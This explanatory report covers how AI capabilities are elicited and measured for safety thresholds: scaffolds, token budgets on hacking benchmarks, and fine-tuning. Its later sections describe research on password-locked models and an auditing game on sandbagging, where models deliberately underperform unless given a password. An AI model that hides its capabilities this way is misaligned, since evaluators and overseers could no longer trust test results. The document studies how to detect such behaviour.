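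Memorisation may have helped, as the researchers suspect that part of the benchmark was in the training data. They saw an agent guess flags from other exercises, and when they told it to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. This affects comparisons between GPT and Gemini models more than the comparison of GPT-4o across the two designs, because GPT-4o's training data was the same in both. Researchers still use the benchmark for weaker systems, as *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) does with small models that run on local hardware.

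### Converting gains into training compute

It's difficult to compare ten extra points on a maths test with ten extra points on a hacking test. Davidson and colleagues deal with this by asking how much more computation a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. They apply the measure to what they call post-training enhancements, which they sort into five kinds:

- *Tool enhancements* teach a model to use something like a web browser.
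- *Prompting enhancements* change the text it reads.
- *Scaffolding enhancements* structure its reasoning and pass information between copies of it.
- *Solution choice enhancements* select among several answers.
- *Data enhancements* produce better material for fine-tuning.

Several of these techniques change the model's weights. For instance, the survey's tool examples all involved some fine-tuning, so their gains did not come from a fixed model.

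Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computation *C* and an enhancement then raises its score. If the developer would have needed computation *C′* to reach the new score without the enhancement, then:

**compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C**

One estimate of the gain from step-by-step reasoning uses PaLM, a Google model. On two sets of maths word problems, the 62-billion-parameter version with a step-by-step prompt did better than the 540-billion-parameter version with an ordinary prompt. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so the larger version took about 540 / 62 = 8.7 times as much. The step-by-step prompt was therefore equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training compute on those problems.

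Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. When an enhancement needed fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A developer could use these figures to decide how large a safety margin to keep, but they are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on the papers that introduced the techniques. Those papers' authors had reasons to choose benchmarks on which their technique did well.

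The PaLM figure is too high, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. Google had trained the largest version on too little data for its size, which made it easier to beat, and estimates based on later models were much lower. Other figures depend on a fitted curve. In one case, they used a curve fitted to only two data points to estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute would add 15 points on a question-answering benchmark. One agent scaffold beat a simpler one by 39 points, which by that estimate is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400.

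The gain can also be high because extra training does little for the task, even if the enhancement helps only slightly. The measure is undefined for many agent scaffolds. A model without tools can't browse the web however long its developer trains it, so no value of *C′* exists. Davidson and colleagues also expect diminishing returns when testers combine techniques, so multiplying the separate gains would overstate the total.

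### The same model in two harnesses

More recent measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. A model's score on each level depends on how few actions it takes compared with a human baseline, and the ratio is squared (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it scores 1%.

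OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they reply, but the benchmark's official harness (another word for scaffold) deleted that reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises earlier material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

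OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and the public games are easier than the private ones. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, found a similar effect in September when it tested GPT-6 Astra on games it does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model has to write visible notes about anything it wants to remember. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for keeping private reasoning and compacting long histories. ARC Prize ran both with different settings for how much the model reasons:

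| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The model's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, but they come from different reasoning settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is about 36 points. A larger budget can't explain the gap, because the Provider Adapter was cheaper at every setting. Even with reasoning set to "none", the model scored much higher in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

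ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure for GPT-6 Astra because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. If each model used its own company's memory features, those features could cause a difference in scores. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 99.9%, which many reports compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage had made this comparison, and points out that the older model's score came from the Standard harness, which makes 62.7% the matching figure for Astra.

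For a capability threshold, the higher score is more informative because it is closer to the performance the model can attain and came from general memory features that OpenAI sells to its customers. A tester who used only the Standard harness would get a fair ranking of models but would seriously underestimate this one.

Barnett and Thiergart thought that future models might need less scaffolding, though they were very unsure. The results partly support their view. GPT-6 Astra got much further than its predecessor in the minimal harness, but a better harness still made a large difference.

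Software can now do some of the scaffold design as well. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) let agents revise their own memory, skills and tools while they played the public ARC-AGI-3 games. It reports clear benefits over a control in which the agent kept refining its play but the scaffold stayed fixed.

### When the scaffold does the work

High scores raise the opposite worry, that testers credit the model with something the scaffold did. Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that can add but not multiply. If the prompt explains in full how to multiply by repeated addition, the model may begin to multiply correctly. It's unclear whether the prompt revealed an existing ability or taught a new one, and they know of no established way to tell.

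Anwar and colleagues see a similar problem when a model works with tools, and mention the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Suppose a model solves 10% of tasks alone, a scaffold without a model solves none, and together they solve 70%. If the model comes first, it contributes 10 points and the scaffold adds 60. If the scaffold comes first, it contributes nothing and the model adds 70. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives the model 40 points and the scaffold 30. They leave open whether this is the right rule for language models.

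*ARC-AGI-3* describes an extreme case, a harness released by its creators that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players, so the model contributes nothing. It also describes a handcrafted harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The creators concluded that such harnesses measure the intelligence of their designers and kept them off the official leaderboard.

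That is reasonable for a benchmark of general intelligence, but a threshold concerns what an attacker could do with the model, regardless of whether the model or the scaffold deserves the credit. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) notes that people can put a released model into any number of scaffolds, most of which its developer doesn't control. The 97.1% result also shows that the model could carry out a suitable strategy once it had one. Crediting the model with the scaffold's contribution becomes an error when the scaffold contains expert knowledge or answers that an attacker would not have. The test then shows what the scaffold's designers knew, and the developer may impose expensive safeguards on a model that adds little.

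One way to check is to run a weaker model in the same scaffold. If the weaker model does nearly as well, the scaffold may supply most of the ability, or the tasks may be easy. The replay harness would score 100% even with Harding and Sharadin's UNIFORM, an imaginary model that picks tokens at random, so it would fail this check.

With 20 attempts at the buffer overflow tasks, the Naptime scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.20 to 1.00 but GPT-3.5 Turbo's only from 0.19 to 0.21, so the scaffold was not solving the tasks by itself. The InterCode-CTF result is less clear. When Turtayev and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, their system solved 71 tasks instead of 81. But o1-preview was still writing the plans, and the exercises were at high-school level, so the small drop could have several causes.

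A weaker model can also fail because it can't operate the scaffold. Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models struggled to chain several tool calls, and their one-sentence change to the prompt suggests that some of the gap between models came from unclear instructions. A low score from the weaker model therefore doesn't rule out hidden help in the scaffold, since the stronger model may be the only one able to use that help. Testers can reduce this doubt by running the scaffold on tasks its designers have never seen, where stored answers would be useless.

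## Inference compute and capability as a curve

Inference compute is the easiest of the four means of elicitation to vary in measured steps, because a tester can double a token budget but not the quality of a prompt. Running the same model in the same scaffold at several budgets gives a capability curve, which plots measured performance against inference compute. AISI published three studies of these curves in March, June and July 2026. Most of the curves for hacking tasks were still rising when the budget ran out.

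### One long attempt or many short ones

Testers can spend extra tokens in two ways. *Serial* compute goes into one longer attempt, in which the model can explore, notice mistakes and fix them. *Parallel* compute goes into several attempts that each start from scratch. With 10 million tokens, a tester could allow one attempt that uses them all or ten attempts of 1 million each.

If each parallel attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are also independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so:

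**chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts, 65% in ten and 88% in twenty. Each extra attempt raises the chance by less than the one before.

Testers report the result as pass@k, which AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in *k* runs. They can't calculate it by putting an average success rate into the formula, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks 20% of the time and the other half never. Its average is 10%, so the formula predicts 65% after ten attempts. It would actually solve about 89% of the first half and none of the second, or 45% overall.

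One success in ten attempts is useful only to somebody who can tell which attempt succeeded. In hacking this is usually easy, because software can check the result. A novice with ten different protocols for growing a virus and no way to test them has to pick one. If the novice picks at random, the chance of success is 10%, the same as with a single attempt.

A checker also makes long attempts more productive, because the model can respond to what the checker finds. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) on 15 hard programming tasks, comparing separate attempts with a loop in which the model revised its code after feedback. With 1,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 80% of the tasks and the loop solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 78% and the loop solved 93%. Fifteen tasks are too few for the exact percentages to be reliable, but the loop clearly did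 better once it had enough tokens for a few revisions.

### The experiments

In the March study, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its hacking tasks, and its partner Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Until late 2025, larger budgets had rarely changed such results, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a failure. The newest models in the study productively used 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

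The June study covered more subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They added existing AISI results on two hacking benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. The seven benchmarks, with the token budget for one attempt, were:

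- *TerminalBench*: 86 tasks on a command line, 10 million tokens.
- *SWE-Bench Pro*: 100 problems in real software projects, 30 million.
- *FrontierMath*: 12 expert-level mathematics problems, 10 million.
- *Humanity's Last Exam*: 100 specialist questions from many academic fields, 5 million.
- *HealthBench*: 100 hard medical conversations, scored against criteria that doctors wrote, 10 million.
- *Cyber CTFs*: 71 self-contained hacking exercises, 50 million.
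- *The Last Ones*: one simulated attack on a corporate network, 100 million.

The Last Ones is the 32-step attack that AISI uses to measure partial progress. The model starts with access to a simulated network that has no active defenders, and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must scout the network, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer software. A human expert would need about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, a late version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

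On the five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues gave each model five attempts at every task without feedback and five with "oracle" feedback. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Without feedback, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. With oracle feedback, it was told whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer. The hacking results all come from runs with oracle feedback. To save money, the researchers had a second model stop an attempt when the last three or more answers were equivalent.

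To draw a curve, they recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first produced a correct answer. The curve's height at a given budget is the share of attempts that succeeded within that budget. If three of five attempts succeed, after 0.4 million, 3 million and 8 million tokens, the curve is at 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% for 5 million and 60% for 10 million. One set of long runs therefore gives the whole curve, with no need to repeat the test at each budget.

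This kind of curve can never fall, because a correct answer still counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports 1,193 cases in which a model answered correctly with a small budget and wrongly with a larger one. The curves therefore describe what someone with a reliable checker could get from the model, which is more than a user who takes the final answer would get.

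A model may work differently when it knows its budget is small. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) accounts for this by running each accounting task separately under several spending limits and telling the model how many tokens it has. Scores still rose with the budget, but the size of the increase varied widely between models.

### Where extra tokens helped

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their own budget with scores at the budget that published evaluations typically use. The last column of the table gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, to make the benchmarks easier to compare.

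| Benchmark | Typical budget (upper end) | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

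TerminalBench's total gain is tiny because the comparison starts so close to the limit that the budget rises by only 37%. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget is nearly as large as FrontierMath's. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, by contrast, gained very little. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and a budget 625 times as large added a third of a point.

HealthBench is the closest of the seven to biology, but it is weak evidence that thresholds for biological weapons depend less on the token budget. The models had no tools on HealthBench, and advising a patient is quite different from designing DNA with software that can check the design. McFadyen and colleagues also can't tell whether the models lacked medical knowledge, the grading had reached its limits or the scaffold was a poor fit.

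The July study and the software results seem to conflict because they measure gains from different baselines. In July, AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. Published evaluations of these benchmarks usually limit time or turns instead of tokens, and the limits vary widely. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that they amount to 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and 0.5 million to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Their table measures the gain from the top of each range, whereas the July figure starts near the bottom. Most of the improvement occurs between those two starting points, so two evaluators could both use a typical budget and get quite different scores.

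The units probably differ as well. On Humanity's Last Exam, the July study reports a gain of about 22% up to 5 million tokens, apparently from the same starting point of 1 million. The June table shows a gain of 11.9 points from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. Since the curve can't fall, the shorter range can't add more points than the longer one. The July figure makes sense if it is relative to the starting score. The models averaged 41.7% at 5 million tokens, so a relative gain of 22% means a rise of 7.5 points from about 34%. If the 25% gain on software tasks is also relative, it is about 13 points.

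Readers can seldom make such corrections themselves. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for these benchmarks and found that 42 did not state a token limit and 57 did not state a turn limit.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where a larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, feedback made no significant difference to whether a model eventually succeeded, plausibly because the model can run code on those tasks and check much of its work itself. AISI likewise thinks that extra compute helps most where models can verify their work.

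Splitting the whole budget into ten separate attempts raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, but by only 2.8 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6.3 on TerminalBench. For this comparison, a HealthBench answer counted as a success if it scored at least 0.38. On the three benchmarks that involve long work with tools, ten short attempts outperformed one long attempt only when the total budget was close to the maximum, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress.

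HealthBench scores thus did not improve with longer attempts, but they improved more than any other benchmark's with repeated attempts. Some of that gain may come from grading errors. A small language model scored the answers, and its scores differed from those of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that runs mostly from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because high and low ones are equally common. That is true of an average, but keeping the best of ten answers tends to select one that the grader scored too high. Humanity's Last Exam largely avoids this problem because its grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers. By the formula for repeated attempts, an error rate that low adds at most about half a percentage point over ten attempts.

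### Whether a curve has stopped rising

If a curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model could reach with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues test for this with the last doubling of the budget. If *y(b)* is the score at budget *b*, the rate of improvement at the cap is:

**g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)**

Dividing the gain from one doubling of tokens by log₁₀(2), which is about 0.301, gives *g*, the gain per tenfold increase. If a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 62% at 10 million, *g* is 2 / 0.301, or about 6.6 percentage points. They treat a curve as flat if *g* is below 1.

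By this test, the curve was still rising for all six models on TerminalBench, all ten on the hacking exercises and three of five on The Last Ones. It was flat for every model on HealthBench. FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam gave mixed results.

A value of 1 corresponds to a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes out of 500 attempts are enough to classify a curve as rising. On FrontierMath, with 60 attempts, one late success is enough. McFadyen and colleagues use the test to describe their curves, but it would be a fragile basis for a decision about a threshold.

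A flat curve can also have several causes. On The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it got stuck early, while Mythos Preview did so because it had completed most of the steps. The scaffold can flatten a curve too. In the runs without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating an answer, usually with tokens left. A higher limit would not have changed those attempts, but a scaffold that pushed the model to try a new approach might have. In *APEX-Accounting*, models used on average 65% of the largest budget. Testers therefore need to report both the budget and how much of it the model used.

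AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the difficulty of the hardest tasks a model can solve has stopped rising as testers add compute. Below such a budget, a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens. The idea depends on performance eventually levelling off. In discussing how to report model ability, METR (2026) notes that a score "at the plateau" has no clear meaning if performance never levels off.

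There is some evidence that performance usually plateaus as inference compute increases. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, finds diminishing returns and an eventual plateau for models from every period it examined. It also estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute, which makes extra inference compute an inefficient substitute for a better model. But knowing that a plateau exists doesn't help much when a tester's compute budget runs out before reaching it, as AISI's did on the hacking exercises.

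### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches an 80% time horizon of 8 hours on hacking tasks, meaning it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 8 hours. In July, AISI estimated the horizon of the best current models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Such a model would be far below the threshold with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one. Both estimates are valid, so if the threshold doesn't specify a token budget, whoever sets the budget for the test determines whether the model crosses it.

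The estimates are rough. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. The 2-hour figure is hard to reconcile with AISI's May report, which noted that with 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt and Mythos Preview solved all six. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to every task in the suite, so failures on shorter tasks can lower it. A developer who looked only at the fitted figure could clear a model that had already solved most of the tasks that take 8 hours or more.

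AISI chose the limit of 2.5 million tokens so it could compare models over time. Without a limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

Small token budgets affect long tasks most. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. This minimum was higher for tasks that take people longer, so inefficiency can't fully explain why longer tasks use more tokens. Roughly, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week's work billions. A limit of 2.5 million tokens is therefore ample for a ten-minute task, but a model may run out partway through a ten-hour task that it could have finished with more. The limit thus removes successes on long tasks, which matter most to a time horizon because it depends on how success declines as tasks get longer.

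The relationship is loose. AISI fits it with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. If this describes how tokens grow with human time, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. The round numbers grow faster than that, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Some tasks are also far from the trend, such as the 8-hour tasks that GPT-5.5 solved with 2.5 million tokens.

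The token budget also affects how fast progress appears, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Suppose an old model's horizon is 30 minutes with a small budget and 1 hour with a large one, while a new model's is 2 hours and 8 hours. The horizon doubles twice with the small budget and three times with the large one over the same period, so the trend is 50% steeper with the large budget. For models released over the year before the July study, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* puts the doubling time at 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller. Both trends are based on a small number of models.

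When McFadyen and colleagues examined individual tasks, they found that newer models solved more of them on every benchmark and, except on HealthBench, solved them more consistently. Token savings were more uneven. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks.

A small token budget, like a poor scaffold, can make a new model look no more capable than an older one already judged safe, because both run out of tokens on the tasks that would show the difference between them. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* found that even the ranking of models can change with the budget.

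### Results since July 2026

Later work has used larger budgets and raised doubts about how best to use them. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, up to 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making code for graphics chips run faster. The problems have no final correct answer, so the researchers compared the best results at different budgets and turned the outcomes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

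These ratings allow a comparison with parallel attempts. If one person makes ten independent attempts at a problem and another makes one, each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first person wins 10 times out of 11, or 91% of the time. A 91% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of 400 Elo points, so a tenfold increase in independent attempts adds 400 points, whatever the problem.

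At small budgets, several agents improved faster within one long session than they would have through independent attempts. They slowed down as the budget grew, and in the pooled results, by the time each agent approached 100 million tokens, it was improving more slowly than independent attempts would have. On one packing puzzle, three sessions of about 33 million tokens beat a single session of 100 million by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons. The three sessions beat ten shorter ones by even more.

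A tester who puts a large budget into one long attempt could therefore see the curve flatten and mistake this for the model's limit. But the best way to split the budget varies. With 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, three of the newer models in McFadyen and colleagues' study did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones.

Token budgets are also a poor common unit for comparing models. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (November 2026), a benchmark in which models design the physical layout of analog circuits, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the first model would get much more done than the second.

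Spending more doesn't help equally on all security tasks either. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, rose with the amount spent per attempt. On a benchmark of defensive investigations, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score while spending less than some lower-scoring runs.

### What larger budgets cost

In the March study, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Repeated runs make testing expensive. At $10 a run, ten attempts at each of the 71 hacking exercises would cost about $7,100 for one model, before testers try a second prompt or scaffold. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, so every further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last.

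By August 2026, some evaluations needed hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a tool that ends repeated runs once the estimate is precise enough. On public benchmarks, the tool cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. Threshold tests allow smaller reductions because they often look for rare successes. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, 100 attempts have only a 63% chance of producing at least one success. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

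Irregular suggests choosing the budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time with a budget of $1 per attempt, 25% with $10 and 30% with $30. The average cost per success is then $100, $40 and $100, respectively. With the smallest budget, nearly every attempt ends too early, and with the largest, the tester pays to prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is useful for judging whether an attack would be worth an attacker's money, but a larger budget can show more capability, as the $30 budget does here with its higher success rate.

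All these figures depend on the price of tokens. AISI points out that as prices fall, capabilities that were once too expensive to use become affordable. Suppose an attempt with 50 million tokens costs $10 and succeeds 10% of the time. If the price falls by 90%, the same $10 buys ten attempts, and the chance of at least one success rises to 65% with the same weights, prompt and scaffold. In the notation for attainable performance, the cost *c(e)* of every procedure has fallen in current dollars, so more procedures fit within a given budget *b*.

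Testers can prepare for falling prices by reporting how much a model must spend to reach a fixed score, a measure METR describes alongside the usual score at a fixed budget. If a model needs 200 million tokens to reach the dangerous level, anyone can recalculate the cost when prices change, without rerunning the test. No such figure exists for a model that can't reach the score at any budget. If a model hasn't reached the score within the tester's budget, falling prices mainly make it cheaper to continue the test.

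## Fine-tuning as revealing or teaching a capability

Fine-tuning is the only elicitation method that changes a model's weights, so a later success is harder to interpret. Suppose a model fails almost every question about repairing a certain engine. Testers train it on 50 worked examples, and it then answers 80% of new questions correctly. The training may have revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Harding and Sharadin's answer depends on whether the training took "very little" computation, a phrase they leave undefined.

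### Four possible criteria

The number of training examples is an imperfect criterion for whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or taught it. If a handful is enough, this suggests the model already had the capability, because it seems to have had too little material to learn from. But a few examples can contain everything that a narrow task requires. For example, if testers train a model on one sentence that gives the eight-digit combination of a safe, the model can learn the combination from that sentence and then produce it.

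Another criterion is whether the fine-tuning data contained the knowledge that the model later used. If testers train a model to comply with harmless requests and it then explains virology, it must have learned the virology in its earlier training. This is good evidence when testers have it, but it doesn't settle cases of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The rewards contain no solutions, yet programs trained this way discovered new strategies in Go. A model can therefore gain an ability that was in neither the fine-tuning data nor its original weights.

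Testers could also compare the computation used for fine-tuning with that used to train the model from scratch. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original computation. But a small share doesn't show that fine-tuning only revealed a capability. Teaching a model the combination of a safe takes almost no computation, and 1% of a $100 million training run is still $1 million, which could pay for a great deal of teaching.

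The most promising criterion compares the information that training adds with the information that the task requires. If a model is trained to output a safe's eight-digit code, training supplies everything, because those digits hold only about 27 bits but are all the information needed to open the safe. Solving school maths problems requires far more information, including some English and arithmetic. If a few hundred bytes of training are enough to make a language model solve such problems, nearly all of that information was already in the model.

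### Password-locked models

Testers can't check these criteria on an ordinary model, because they don't know in advance what it can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding abilities in models.

Under one definition, a model *possesses* a capability if it would give good answers under some reasonable prompt. A prompt that supplies the ability, such as one that includes a French–English dictionary in a translation test, doesn't count.

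To lock a model, the researchers trained it to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when the password was missing or wrong. The default password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The locked model's score with the password shows what it can do. The researchers then fine-tuned it without the password and measured how much of that performance came back.

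They did this for writing code, solving competition maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. On the three tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. A tester judging by the number of examples might have concluded that training taught the model to answer these questions, although it already had the ability.

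Demonstrations from one area usually unlocked capabilities in others too. Training on one group of maths topics restored performance on the rest, and this largely held even when each area had its own password. The training examples didn't cover the other topics, so this result supports the criterion based on the knowledge in the training data.

Recovery was incomplete when the demonstrations were poor. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often remained far below their hidden level, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Even good demonstrations didn't fully restore the ability to explain mistakes in code. The model had learned this ability through reinforcement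 learning and couldn't reach the same level by imitating reference answers.

When the researchers had no good demonstrations, they used reinforcement learning. In one version, the model produced 640 answers, they trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the performance on code and on explaining mistakes, but only if the locked model already gave some good answers. On maths, the locked model imitated a very weak one and produced too few correct solutions to learn from. A model that had learned to output random tokens produced no good answers to reward.

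Fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes, so a lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to remove. To test this, the researchers trained small models on a toy task of applying simple functions to rows of digits. Models that had the lock from the beginning of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later, but the total was still small.

Elicitation may be harder in practice than these experiments suggest. The researchers had trained the strong behaviour before hiding it, which may have made it easier to recover than an ability no one has ever elicited. The locks also followed a simple rule, while a real model's performance could depend on its circumstances in more complicated ways.

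### Training models that hide nothing

The password experiments show that training on a few examples usually recovers an ability that is already present. But a few examples could also teach a new ability. To check for this, researchers need to give the same training to models without a hidden ability.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. One team built five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other three had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, but performed normally. The second team had to identify the underperformers. It classified one of the five models correctly when it could only read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, and two when it could also train them.

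For each test, the second team trained the model repeatedly on a single transcript in which Claude solved one of the problems. The full analysis after the contest showed that this restored the hidden performance of both underperformers. On InterCode-CTF, the high-school hacking benchmark, the password raised one model's score by 13 percentage points and training raised it by about 35, so removing the lock can't explain about 22 points of the gain from training.

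Models that weren't hiding any capability also improved. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, though part of that could be luck, because the team kept the version from the stage of training that scored highest on the test. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a single demonstration taught them all the moves they had to repeat.

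Another way to unlock a model is to train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Taylor and colleagues note that this had worked in earlier studies, including one by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025). In Taylor and colleagues' own experiment, it didn't improve any model's performance and made performance worse on most tasks. They suggest that the earlier studies succeeded because the training examples were much closer to the tests.

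### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train a *base model*, which has mainly learned to continue text, to reason well about maths and programming. Software checks each answer, and the training makes reasoning that leads to correct answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this adds new reasoning abilities or makes the model use existing ones more reliably.

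Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, varying the number of attempts allowed per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of one set of maths problems than its trained version did.

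For example, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time, and training makes it solve six of them every time and the other four never. The trained model solves 60% of the problems however many attempts it gets, while the base model solves on average 2% with one attempt and about 99% with 256.

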